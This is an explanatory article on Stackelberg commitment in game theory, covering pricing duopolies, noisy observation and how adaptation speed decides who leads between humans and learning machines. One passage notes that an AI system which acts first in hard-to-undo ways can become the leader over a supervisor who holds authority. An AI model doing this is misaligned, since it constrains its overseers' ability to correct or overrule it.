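# Who should commit first when AI agents and humans share a decision space

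## Leaders, followers and what a commitment is worth

Two cars approach a gap between parked vehicles that is wide enough for only one. Each driver can go or wait. If both go, they end up nose to nose or collide. If both wait, they lose time and still have the same problem. Each driver would most like to go while the other waits, but would much rather wait than crash. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) asked who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a narrow road. Whether both drivers are human or one is software, each acts on a guess about what the other will accept, and the logic of the situation alone does not settle who backs up.

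Suppose, though, that one driver keeps her speed and pulls into the middle of the road, early and in plain view. The other driver's decision is now easy. He can see that she is going, so he waits. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect each other, she is the leader and he is the follower. The leader fixes its action or strategy first, expecting the other party to respond, and the follower responds after seeing or learning what the leader does. Her move works because it is a commitment, a choice that the other party can see and believes will not change.

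The model comes from *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934), in which the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market where one firm sets its output before its rival does. Game theorists now use the term "Stackelberg game" for any situation in which one party commits and another responds.

### The terms and the formula

A payoff is a number representing how much a party values an outcome. A pure strategy is one action taken with certainty, and a mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. A party's best response is the action with the highest payoff for that party, given what the other is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and it is the standard prediction for games where neither party moves first. The narrow gap has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, one for each driver going first,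 which is a reasonable explanation for why people hesitate there.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader picks its best commitment, knowing that the follower will best respond. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the leader's payoff and *v*(*x*, *y*) for the follower's when the leader plays *x* and the follower plays *y*. Let BR(*x*) be the follower's best response to *x*, the *y* that makes *v*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible. The leader then solves:

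> choose *x* to maximise *u*(*x*, BR(*x*))

In a Nash equilibrium, each party takes the other's strategy as given and checks whether changing its own would leave it better off. A leader cannot take the follower's strategy as given, because the follower's reply depends on the action *x* that the leader chooses. A leader may therefore sensibly commit to an action that is not its best response to what the follower ends up doing.

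### A game worth 1, 2 or 2.5

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through a small game in which this matters. The row player chooses Up or Down, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose at the same time, the row player should pick Up, which gives it more than Down whether the column player picks Left (1 rather than 0) or Right (3 rather than 2). The column player can work this out, and it does better with Left against Up. Both get 1, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

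Suppose now that the row player commits to Down before the column player chooses. Right gives the column player 1 and Left gives it nothing, so it picks Right, and the row player gets 2. The row player has doubled its payoff by committing to an action that is worse than Up in both columns. But once the column player has settled on Right, the row player could get 3 by switching to Up. As Conitzer points out, that temptation makes a bare announcement worthless. If the row player promises Down but is still free to play Up, the column player will expect Up and choose Left.

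The row player does better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let *p* be the probability of Up. Left then gives the column player *p* on average and Right gives 1 − *p*, so Right is the best response as long as *p* is below one half. The row player then gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + *p*. Conitzer's example is *p* = 0.49, which yields 2.49, and the average approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half. Above one half, the column player switches to Left and the row player's average drops to *p*, which is at most 1.

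The same procedure works for larger games. For each reply the follower might give, the leader finds the best mix that makes that reply a best response, then chooses the mix with the highest payoff. In the example, the best mix that induces Left is Up for certain, worth 1 to the leader, and the best mix that induces Right is 50/50, worth 2.5. Finding each mix is a linear programme (a weighted sum to maximise under linear constraints), which computers can solve efficiently even when the game has many actions.

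In this game, the follower has good reason to object to the mixed commitment but not to the pure one. The column player gets 1 in simultaneous play and 1 when the row player commits to Down, but only 0.5 under the 50/50 mix. The players' combined payoff is 2 in simultaneous play and 3 under either commitment. Committing to Down therefore adds one unit of value, all of which goes to the leader. Switching from Down to the mix adds nothing to the total and moves half a unit from the follower to the leader.

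A mixed commitment works because the follower knows the odds but not which action was drawn. If the row player instead tossed a coin and committed to the result, the follower would see that result before choosing. Half the time it would see Up and play Left, and half the time it would see Down and play Right, so the row player would average 1.5, less than it gets from always committing to Down.

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) treats the value of pure commitment and the value of mixed commitment as separate quantities, which are easy to confuse. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Conitzer's game with one unit added to each of the leader's payoffs, and concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic policies gains nothing by committing. Its own example contradicts this. The leader gets 2 without commitment, 3 by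 committing to its second action and 3.5 by committing to a mixed strategy, so a deterministic leader captures two thirds of the gain.

### When the follower is indifferent

At exactly *p* = ½ the column player is indifferent, because either reply gives it 0.5, but the row player gets 2.5 from Right and only 0.5 from Left. The formula above doesn't cover such ties, because BR(*x*) is then a set of replies rather than a single one. Theorists complete it by assuming that the follower breaks ties either in the leader's favour (a strong Stackelberg equilibrium) or against the leader (a weak Stackelberg equilibrium).

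> strong: choose *x* to maximise the largest *u*(*x*, *y*) among the *y* in BR(*x*)
>
> weak: choose *x* to maximise the smallest *u*(*x*, *y*) among the *y* in BR(*x*)

Most researchers use the strong version even when the follower is an opponent, partly because a best commitment may not exist under the weak version. In Conitzer's game, the row player can secure any payoff below 2.5, but if it commits to a probability of exactly one half, its payoff drops to 0.5, so for every commitment there is a slightly better one. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in a wider class of games that allows for attitudes to risk, where an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one may not.

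The other reason is that the leader can often nudge the follower. Moving from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers the row player's payoff by a hundredth of a unit and makes Right the column player's only best response, so the leader no longer needs the follower to be friendly.

However, the nudge is not always available. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give an example in which a defender has one patrol, four targets and four fixed schedules. The strong equilibrium gives the defender −1/3, assuming that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers. But the defender can only adjust its coverage one schedule at a time, and every small adjustment makes some other target more attractive. The best outcome it can achieve near that strategy is −2/3, while a quite different mix of schedules guarantees it almost −1/2. A defender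 who trusted the strong equilibrium would overestimate its safety and choose the wrong patrol strategy.

Even where nudging works, it leaves the leader close to a point where the follower could switch to a reply that is worse for the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that in almost all finite two-player games the leader's best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another reply that is equally good for itself but strictly worse for the leader. They also showed that the leader's potential loss from an unstable best commitment is rarely negligible.

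In Conitzer's game, the row player loses 2 if the column player carelessly picks Left, while at *p* = 0.49 the column player loses only 0.02. If the row player had committed to Down, the column player would lose 1 by the same mistake, so the mistake is much less likely. The row player can also choose a point between these extremes. Its payoff is 2 + *p* and the follower gains 1 − 2*p* by choosing correctly, so accepting a payoff of 2.4 instead of 2.49 raises the follower's gain from 0.02 to 0.2. That looks like a good trade against a human follower or a program that is still learning.

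### When committing cannot hurt

Committing to a pure strategy can backfire. A player who commits to Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, loses to Paper. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The result extends to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

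Conitzer gives the intuition for the Nash case. If the leader commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower might have played in that equilibrium is still a best response. The leader therefore does at least as well as in the equilibrium if ties go its way, and it can still look for a better commitment. If ties may go against the leader, its range of possible payoffs from committing is still at least as favourable as its range across Nash equilibria. This complication is minor in almost all games, because the leader can get as close as it likes to the strong value however ties break.

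In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal mixed commitment neither helps nor hurts. An example is committing to play Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability.

Some of the theorem's conditions are demanding. It concerns two players, and von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. The follower must learn the leader's probabilities and best respond to them. The leader must also know the follower's payoffs well enough to predict that response, and a small error can greatly reduce the leader's own payoff. Suppose the column player in Conitzer's game values the Up–Left outcome at 1.2 instead of 1. Its switching point moves from 0.5 to about 0.45. If the row player still assumes the value is 1 and commits to *p* = 0.49, the column player will choose Left and the row player will average 0.49, about half of what it would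 have had without committing.

The comparison is also between what the leader earns and what the same player would earn under a different order of play. It does not imply that the leader earns more than the follower, and in some games it earns less.

### Moving first, being unable to change course, and having authority

People often treat these as one thing, and in the narrow gap they may well coincide. They come apart easily.

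A party that moves first leads only if the follower can see the move. Otherwise the follower has nothing to respond to, and the two are back in the simultaneous game. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about learned systems, where a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. He lists frozen weights, the fixed internal parameters of a trained model, as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment. Freezing the weights stops the policy from drifting, but the follower still has to know that they are frozen and what behaviour they produce. A party can also lead while acting last if it binds itself in advance to a rule for reacting.

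Being unable to change course matters more, though it is not sufficient either. Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. A seller who does hear of it might pay the third party to release the buyer, which would reopen the bargaining. If both sides bind themselves by letter before either letter arrives, they hold incompatible positions and there is no sale.

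Commitment also comes in degrees. A firm may be able to promise an output within some range but not an exact figure. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders of this kind. When the available promises divide the leader's options into successive intervals, its payoff lies between the simultaneous level and the full Stackelberg level. With other menus of promises, the leader can end up below its worst simultaneous payoff, so a little commitment power can be worse than none.

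Authority can work against commitment, because a negotiator with less power to decide can hold a firmer position. In Schelling's account, an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 is in a stronger position than a buyer with full discretion, provided the seller knows that the board cannot meet again in time to raise the limit. He also describes union negotiators who stir up their own members before wage talks until the negotiators could not accept a lower wage even if they wanted to.

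Conversely, a party can lead without having any right to. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* mentions pedestrians who cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. The truck drivers have the right of way but brake anyway. Similarly, a supervisor may have full authority to overrule an AI system, but if the system acts first in ways that are hard to undo, and the supervisor adjusts plans around what it has done, the system is the leader and the supervisor is the follower.

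## When it pays to move first and when to wait

Whether committing beats simultaneous play is a separate question from whether leading beats following. Leading is better than following in one small market and worse in another. Both markets have two identical firms with no costs, and each firm maximizes its own profit.

### Competing in quantities, competing in prices

Suppose the firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm produces *q*, the other's best response is (12 − *q*)/2. When they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

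A firm that can commit first produces 6. The follower's best response is 3, and the price drops to 3. The leader earns 18, which is 2 more than if both firms chose at once, while the follower earns 9, which is 7 less. Overproducing pays because the follower cuts back by half a unit for every extra unit from the leader, so the price falls only half as far as it would if the follower kept its output fixed.

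Suppose the firms set prices instead, and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. The best response to a rival's price of *p* is 3 + *p*/4. If they move at the same time, each charges 4, sells 8 and earns 32. If one leads, it raises its price to about 4.29, knowing that the follower will raise its price as well, though only to about 4.07. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2.

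Both firms gain from having a leader, but each would rather be the follower. *Endogenous price leadership* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives a short argument for this for identical firms in price markets of this kind. If the follower copied the leader's price, both would earn about 33.1 here. The follower earns slightly more by undercutting, which takes customers from the leader. The leader still earns more than in simultaneous play, because it could have charged 4 and chose not to.

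In economics, a reaction curve shows one party's best response to each action the other might take. Gal-Or (1985) proved that, with two players, the first mover earns more than its opponent if these curves slope downwards, and the second mover earns more if they slope upwards, as restated in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011). Roughly, it is better to lead when the other side's best reply to a firm move is to back down, and better to follow when its best reply is to move in the same direction but not as far.

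Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, found an exception to this rule in quantity markets where firms have private information about demand. The leader's output reveals what it knows, so it produces less to try to make demand look weak. The follower usually works out the truth anyway, and over a wide range of conditions it ends up better off.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe another exception, in which each firm's owners can publicly set their manager's objective before either firm produces. In the quantity market above, the follower's owners would do best to have their manager maximise profit plus 4 for every unit sold. Facing this more aggressive manager, the leader produces only 4, the follower produces 6 and the price falls to 2. The leader earns 8 and the follower 12. The follower has in effect moved first, because its owners fixed how it would respond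 before the leader chose its output. Anyone who sets a software agent's objective and lets the other side see it could do the same.

### When a visible move loses

In both markets, the leader cannot do worse by going first, because it can always choose 4 and get the simultaneous-move outcome.

In matching pennies, moving first in plain view is a disadvantage. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In simultaneous play, each should show heads half the time, and each breaks even on average. If the first player puts down heads where the second can see it, the second shows tails and wins every time.

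Von Stengel and Zamir's guarantee for mixed commitments would protect the first player only while the opponent can't see which move has been randomly drawn. An opponent who can read a deterministic program's code can predict its move, so in a game like this the program would be better off moving at the same time or second.

### Who wants which role

In a symmetric game, both parties want the same role, so at most one of them can get it. In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2003) proved under fairly mild conditions that the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. He notes that this makes it difficult for the players to agree on the order themselves.

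Both parties can want the same party to lead only if they differ in some way. Suppose each side in a contest spends money to win a prize, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The prize is worth 300 to the favourite and 200 to the underdog. If they move simultaneously, the favourite spends 72 and the underdog 48. If the underdog leads, it spends only about 33, the favourite responds with about 67, and both do better than in simultaneous play. If the favourite leads, it spends 112.5 to discourage the underdog, which is slightly better for the favourite than simultaneous play but much worse for the underdog.

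| Average payoff to | Leading | Following | Simultaneous play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm, quantity market | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Either firm, price market | 32.1 | 33.2 | 32 |
| Favourite in the contest | 112.5 | 133.3 | 108 |
| Underdog in the contest | 33.3 | 12.5 | 32 |

The contest produces agreement because the two reaction curves slope in opposite directions near the simultaneous outcome. The favourite spends more when the underdog does, while the underdog spends less when the favourite spends more. *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann, 2010) showed that these slopes, together with whether each party's action helps or hurts the other, are enough to predict whether a leader will emerge. The result assumes that each order of play has a single equilibrium. If the first party's action helps the second but the second's action hurts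 the first, the predictions reverse, and two downward-sloping curves favour having a leader.

### Letting the parties choose when to move

Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) built the standard model of how an order of moves might emerge without anyone imposing it. In one version, each party chooses whether to move early or late without knowing the other's choice. Both then announce their choices and have to stick to them. If they chose the same period, they move simultaneously. Otherwise, the late mover sees the early mover's action before responding.

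The table above is enough to solve this game. In the quantity market, a firm does better by moving early whatever its rival does (18 rather than 16 if the rival waits, 16 rather than 9 if it doesn't), so both move early and neither leads. In the price market, each firm prefers the opposite timing to its rival's, so either could end up as leader, and the model doesn't determine which. In the contest, the underdog gains by moving early whatever the favourite does, and the favourite, knowing this, waits.

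Hamilton and Slutsky's other version changes one rule, so that a party can move early only by committing to a specific quantity or price before it knows whether the other is doing the same. This reverses the prediction for the quantity market. Committing early to 4 units is now pointless, because a firm that waits never does worse and sometimes does better. If we exclude that option, then in every remaining pure-strategy equilibrium, one firm commits to 6 units and the other waits. If both firms commit to 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

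The model does not determine who leads. Van Damme and Hurkens study this question in a price market where one firm has lower costs than the other. Both firms would rather follow, but the high-cost firm gains more from following and so holds out longer, and the low-cost firm gives in and leads. Their argument uses risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that looks safer to players who are unsure which one to expect. In their earlier work on quantity markets, the low-cost firm also leads, but there the leader has the better role. So the firm that ends up leading did not necessarily want to lead.

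When both parties want to follow, something has to stop them from waiting forever. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) models two retailers selling old stock at old prices after replacement costs have risen. Each would like the other to raise its price first, because customers would then switch to the cheaper shop. But the extra customers empty its shelves faster, and if it waits too long, it cannot fill its orders. If each retailer must fix the date of its increase in advance, no predictable pair of dates is stable. A retailer that expects to go first would gain by waiting a little longer, and if both plan the same date, either would gain by going just before it. In equilibrium, both choose their dates at random.

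### What a commitment needs

The leader in the quantity market earns 18 rather than 16 only if it is bound by its choice, the follower sees and believes that choice, and the leader knows enough about the follower to predict its response.

The leader's commitment must be binding because, once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would like to cut its own output from 6 to 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. A follower that expects this cut will produce 3.75 instead of 3, which changes the leader's preferred output again, and the adjustments end only when both are back at 4.

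A real commitment that the follower misses or takes for a bluff is worse for the leader than no commitment. The follower produces 4 while the leader is stuck producing 6, so the leader earns 12 instead of the 16 it would have earned without committing.

It is easy to overlook how much the leader needs to know about the follower. If the follower's manager has the objective described above and the leader doesn't know it, the leader will produce 6, the follower will respond with 5, and the leader will earn 6 instead of the 8 it could have earned. People are harder to predict than this follower, whose objective is a simple formula.

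Two experiments tested Hamilton and Slutsky's model. Both used the quantity market above with outputs doubled and profits multiplied by four, so theory predicts that each firm earns 64 under simultaneous play, while a leader produces 12 and earns 72 and a follower produces 6 and earns 36. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, had students announce whether they would produce early or late over 30 rounds. In the sessions that matched players at random, moving early should have been the obvious choice, yet only 57% of choices in the first ten rounds were early, rising to 72% in the last ten. The players had some reason to hesitate, since leaders earned 48.7 on average in the last ten rounds, while players who moved simultaneously earned about 56.

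Leaders did badly because followers punished them and lost little by doing so. If a leader produces 10 units, a follower who produces one unit more than its best response lowers its own payoff by 1 and the leader's by 10.

*To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) tests the version in which moving early means committing to a quantity. Of 543 early commitments, only 53 were to the 12 units that theory recommends. In theory, followers should have produced 12 units minus half the leader's output. The line that best fits their actual choices is 6.98 plus 0.154 times the leader's output, so they tended to produce more when the leader did, which punished leaders for large commitments and rewarded them for holding back. Against a follower who responded along that line, a leader could earn a profit of at most about 63, by producing 7.4 units, and would earn about 38 by producing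 12. The advantage of leading in this market had therefore disappeared, even though the followers saw every move perfectly and had no reason to doubt it. An AI system that computed its commitment from the profit table alone would make the same mistake as the students who committed to large quantities.

### If the follower might misread the move

Models of commitment usually assume that one party moves first and that the other observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption, relaxed the second very slightly, and argued that the first-mover advantage then vanishes.

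His example has the same strategic structure as the game from Conitzer's work in the previous section, so we can reuse those payoffs. If the row player commits to Down, the column player chooses Right, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. Now suppose the column player sees the row player's move correctly 99% of the time and sees the wrong move otherwise.

There is no equilibrium in which the row player plays Down with certainty. If there were, the column player would know the move before looking, so it would treat an observation of Up as one of the rare errors and still play Right. But if the column player plays Right whatever it sees, the row player can switch to Up and get 3. The only equilibrium in pure strategies has the row player choosing Up and the column player choosing Left regardless of what it observes. Each gets 1, exactly as if nobody had moved first. The argument holds even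 if the error rate is one in a million, but it fails if the rate is zero, because seeing Up would then prove that the row player had chosen Up.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this result depends on considering only pure strategies. The noisy game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. With a 1% error rate, the row player chooses Down 99% of the time in this equilibrium. The column player always plays Right when it sees Down. When it sees Up, a genuine Up and a misread Down are equally likely, so it is indifferent between its two moves. It then plays Right about 49% of the time, which makes the row player indifferent between Up and Down. The row player's average payoff is 1.99, which is 0.01 less than it would be without noise.

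With 10% errors, the row player would still average about 1.88 in the corresponding equilibrium. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example at different levels of observation accuracy. The high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the observation is right at least 75% of the time. There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader hardly ever makes the committed move.

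Researchers agree on the mathematics but disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a selection theory that picks the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Schlag (2001) instead modeled populations of players that learn or evolve under a wide variety of rules, and found that almost all of these rules allow the outcome with no first-mover advantage, which is often the only one selected.

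Laboratory results support van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a version of Bagwell's game with observations that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders were making the Stackelberg move by the fifth and last round. With 10% noise, only 7 of 20 made it at first, but 14 did by the end, and in a longer session 9 of 11 did so in each of the last three rounds. Followers who observed the Stackelberg move treated it as accurate in all but 16 of 212 cases. Leaders noticed this and committed more often. Fairness interfered less than in the market experiments because Huck and Müller deliberately chose payoffs that offered no equal split.

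Bagwell's argument depends on the follower being so certain of the leader's choice that it ignores what it observes. The observation matters again if the follower is unsure, which happens when the leader randomizes and can happen when the leader has private information. Maggi (1999) found in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* that commitment can keep its value despite the noise when the leader knows something the follower doesn't. In many real cases the follower also sees only part of what the leader does, which Conitzer (2016) models in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*. Attackers may not observe a security patrol at all.

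Commitment can lose its value when the first move is slightly burdensome to observe, just as it can when the observation is noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. For example, a supervisor might have to open a log to see what an AI system has committed to. If she is sure what the log contains, she has no reason to open it, and if she never opens it, the system's actual choice cannot influence hers. This result assumes fully rational players. When players are only fairly likely to choose the better action, commitment regains its value, and a supervisor who thinks the system might have made a mistake has a reason to check the log.

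## How the speed of adaptation decides who leads

Many interactions have no single first move because both sides keep adjusting to each other. Who leads then depends on each side's adaptation rate, which is how quickly it changes its behaviour in response to the other's.

In the quantity market from the previous section, the price is 12 minus total output. Suppose one firm can change its output once a month and its rival can change every day. The slow firm starts at 4 units, the rival settles on 4, and each earns 16. The next month the slow firm tries 5. Within days the rival cuts back to 3.5, its best response, and stays there for the rest of the month, so the slow firm earns about 17.5. At 6 units it earns 18, and at 7 it is back to 17.5. It therefore settles on 6, the Stackelberg leader's output.

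Nobody chose this firm as leader. Its slowness acted as a commitment because its output could not change before the rival had reacted, and the rival had weeks to see it. The slow firm didn't need to know the rival's costs, because it could measure its own profit after the rival had settled.

A slow party is in the leader's position, but it earns the leader's payoff only if it judges each move by what happens after the other side has reacted. Suppose the speeds stay the same, but each month the slow firm picks its best response to the rival's current output. Because it takes that output as given, both firms drift back to the simultaneous-move outcome of 4 units each, just as they did in the previous section when the leader was free to revise its output.

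If both parties adapt at similar speeds, there may be no stable order of leader and follower. *Deep mechanism design* discusses this problem for AI planners that design economic rules for players who are also learning. If the planner and players learn at similar rates, the planner's rules fit the players' past behavior, and the learning can become unstable. One remedy is to let the players adapt quickly to each set of rules and to update the rules only after many batches of players, which makes the planner the leader by design.

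### Platforms that retrain faster than people adapt

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) works out the theory for decision rules that people try to game. For example, if a bank lends on the basis of credit scores, applicants may sign up for extra credit cards to raise their scores. In earlier models, the bank was the leader and applicants immediately gave their best response. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time.

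The model divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower party updates once, and then the faster party updates many times. The people subject to the decision-maker's rule, called agents, adapt on a fixed schedule. The decision-maker chooses to update either more slowly than the agents ("proactive") or faster ("reactive"). A reactive decision-maker is the follower, even though it updates faster.

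For example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, getting past today's filter is nearly worthless. They do better to choose emails that the filter will let through after it has retrained on them.

Under the main theorem, either order of play can emerge from ordinary learning if the agents are no-regret learners, whose average payoff over time approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. A proactive decision-maker deploys slightly varied versions of its rule, waits for the agents to adapt, measures its loss and moves towards the versions that did better. Its average loss then approaches what it would get as Stackelberg leader, because the total excess over *T* epochs grows no faster than *T* to the power ¾. A reactive decision-maker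 only has to retrain until it reaches its best response within each epoch, and the agents' average loss then approaches what they would get as leaders.

Most of these guarantees require a very large gap in speed. One result needs only a fixed number of fast updates per epoch, provided the agents use gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that reduces their loss fastest) and start each epoch where they finished the last. The decision-maker also has to know how fast the agents adapt, which a large platform could estimate from how quickly its data drift.

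### Why a platform might prefer to follow

Zrnic and colleagues found two standard prediction problems in which the platform and the agents both do at least as well when the agents lead as when the platform does. This may be surprising, since a platform with more data and computing power might be expected to want to lead.

The simpler problem is linear regression. For example, a lender might predict repayment by multiplying one number in each applicant's file by a weight. Among honest applicants, this number has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the right weight is 1. Applicants want the highest possible prediction and can inflate the number by up to 2.

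If the lender leads, applicants inflate by the full 2 whatever the weight, so the lender's best weight is only 0.2. The applicants gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the gaming adds 0.4 to the lender's loss. If the applicants lead, they have to consider how the lender will retrain. After inflation of *μ*, the lender's best weight is 1/(1 + *μ*²), so the applicants gain *μ*/(1 + *μ*²), which is highest at *μ* = 1. They inflate by only 1 because the lender would give a more inflated number too little weight. The weight rises to 0.5, the applicants gain 0.5, and the lender's added loss falls to 0.25.

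This example depends on the lender's formula having no constant term. With one, the lender could subtract the typical inflation from every file, which would undo the gaming completely, and the order of play would no longer matter.

The other problem is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Here only people whose true answer is "no" manipulate their data, so subtracting the same amount from everyone would penalise the honest. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse when the agents lead, and that both do better for some parameters. They also simulated 50,000 epochs with 200 fast updates in each. With a manipulation limit of 2, both sides gained from having the agents lead when 10% or 50% of people were true positives. At 90%, or with a limit of 1, both orders gave the same result. Having the agents lead therefore helps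 when there is a lot of manipulation to restrain.

The model also treats the whole population as one player. In the lender example, any single applicant would gain by inflating to 2 if everyone else stopped at 1, because one file barely affects the retraining. Applicants can lead this way only if they act together.

Ride-share drivers have managed to act first and make a pricing algorithm respond to them. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* describes an Uber fare as a base cost plus a surge fee that depends on demand and the supply of drivers. Zrnic and colleagues cite fieldwork by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed drivers agreeing to log off at the same time. The algorithm detected a shortage and raised prices, and the drivers then logged back on. It is hard to see what the platform or its passengers gained from the algorithm's response.

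### Choosing to be slow

In this model, only the decision-maker can choose its speed. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides could choose and both wanted to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, and they might never interact.

In price markets like those in the previous section, the follower has the better role, so speed is worth paying for. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe a service that reacts to competitors' price changes within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79. Brown and MacKay modelled such markets in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) and found that when one firm can reprice more often than the other, prices end up between the simultaneous and the Stackelberg levels. If each firm's best response to a higher rival price is to raise its own, the faster firm charges less and earns more. Their data fit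 this pattern. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, they tracked hourly prices of allergy drugs at five US online retailers, and the faster retailers reacted quickly to the slower ones and had consistently lower prices.

The slower firm, as the price leader, also does slightly better than it would in simultaneous play. *Algorithmic collusion* notes that a firm might stay slow for this reason, even though its rival earns more.

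*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) studies firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn, and finds that they do best with ones that learn slowly. The algorithms eventually reach competitive prices, but the firms profit from high prices until then. A regulator who checks only the final prices would miss this period of high prices.

### What people do against slow and fast machines

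Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested adaptation speed on people. The work appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Each participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number *h* and saw a bar whose height showed their current cost. The only instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The machine chose its own number *m*, which the screen did not show. The costs were:

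> person: ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125
>
> machine: ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The person's cost is lowest at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both numbers are zero, so their objectives are neither identical nor directly opposed. The person's best response is *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15, and the machine's is to copy the person, *m* = *h*. The table gives the outcomes these formulas predict.

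| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads with a fixed action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine leads with a response rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. In the first, the machine used gradient descent at one of seven speeds. At the fastest speed, it copied the cursor almost instantly, and people settled near 0.2, the outcome in which the person leads. At the slowest, they settled near −0.2, the Nash outcome. In both conditions, the average position was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted one and far from the alternative. By the table's figures, a person facing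 the fast machine has a little over half the cost of a person facing the slow one, while the machine's cost is the same, so in this game the machine could let the person lead without doing worse itself.

The experimenters held the "slowest" machine at −0.2, its Nash action, so it did not adapt at all. That condition shows that people best respond to a fixed machine, but not what a slow machine would achieve if it were trying to lead. A machine fixed at −0.08 would have had a cost of 0.016 instead of 0.020.

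People got the leader's outcome against the fast machine because the bar they watched as they moved the cursor already reflected the machine's reaction. The monthly firm did the same thing when it tried 5, 6 and 7 units. Chasnov and colleagues note that if the person had also used gradient descent, taking the machine's action as given, changing the speeds would not have moved the resting point.

Pairs of people, who presumably adapt at similar speeds, tend to reach a Nash equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), two people playing movement games against each other mostly did so. When one person played both sides, using both hands, the outcomes were cooperative.

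### How a display can cost people the lead

If people lead by watching total results, what they see on the screen should matter. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a similar game where the person and the AI each chose up to two numbers. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. As the AI got faster, the outcome in this group moved from near the Nash outcome to near the human-led one, as in the earlier study. The AI's own cost was lowest at a middle speed, so a designer who tuned the speed to minimize that cost would have chosen neither extreme.

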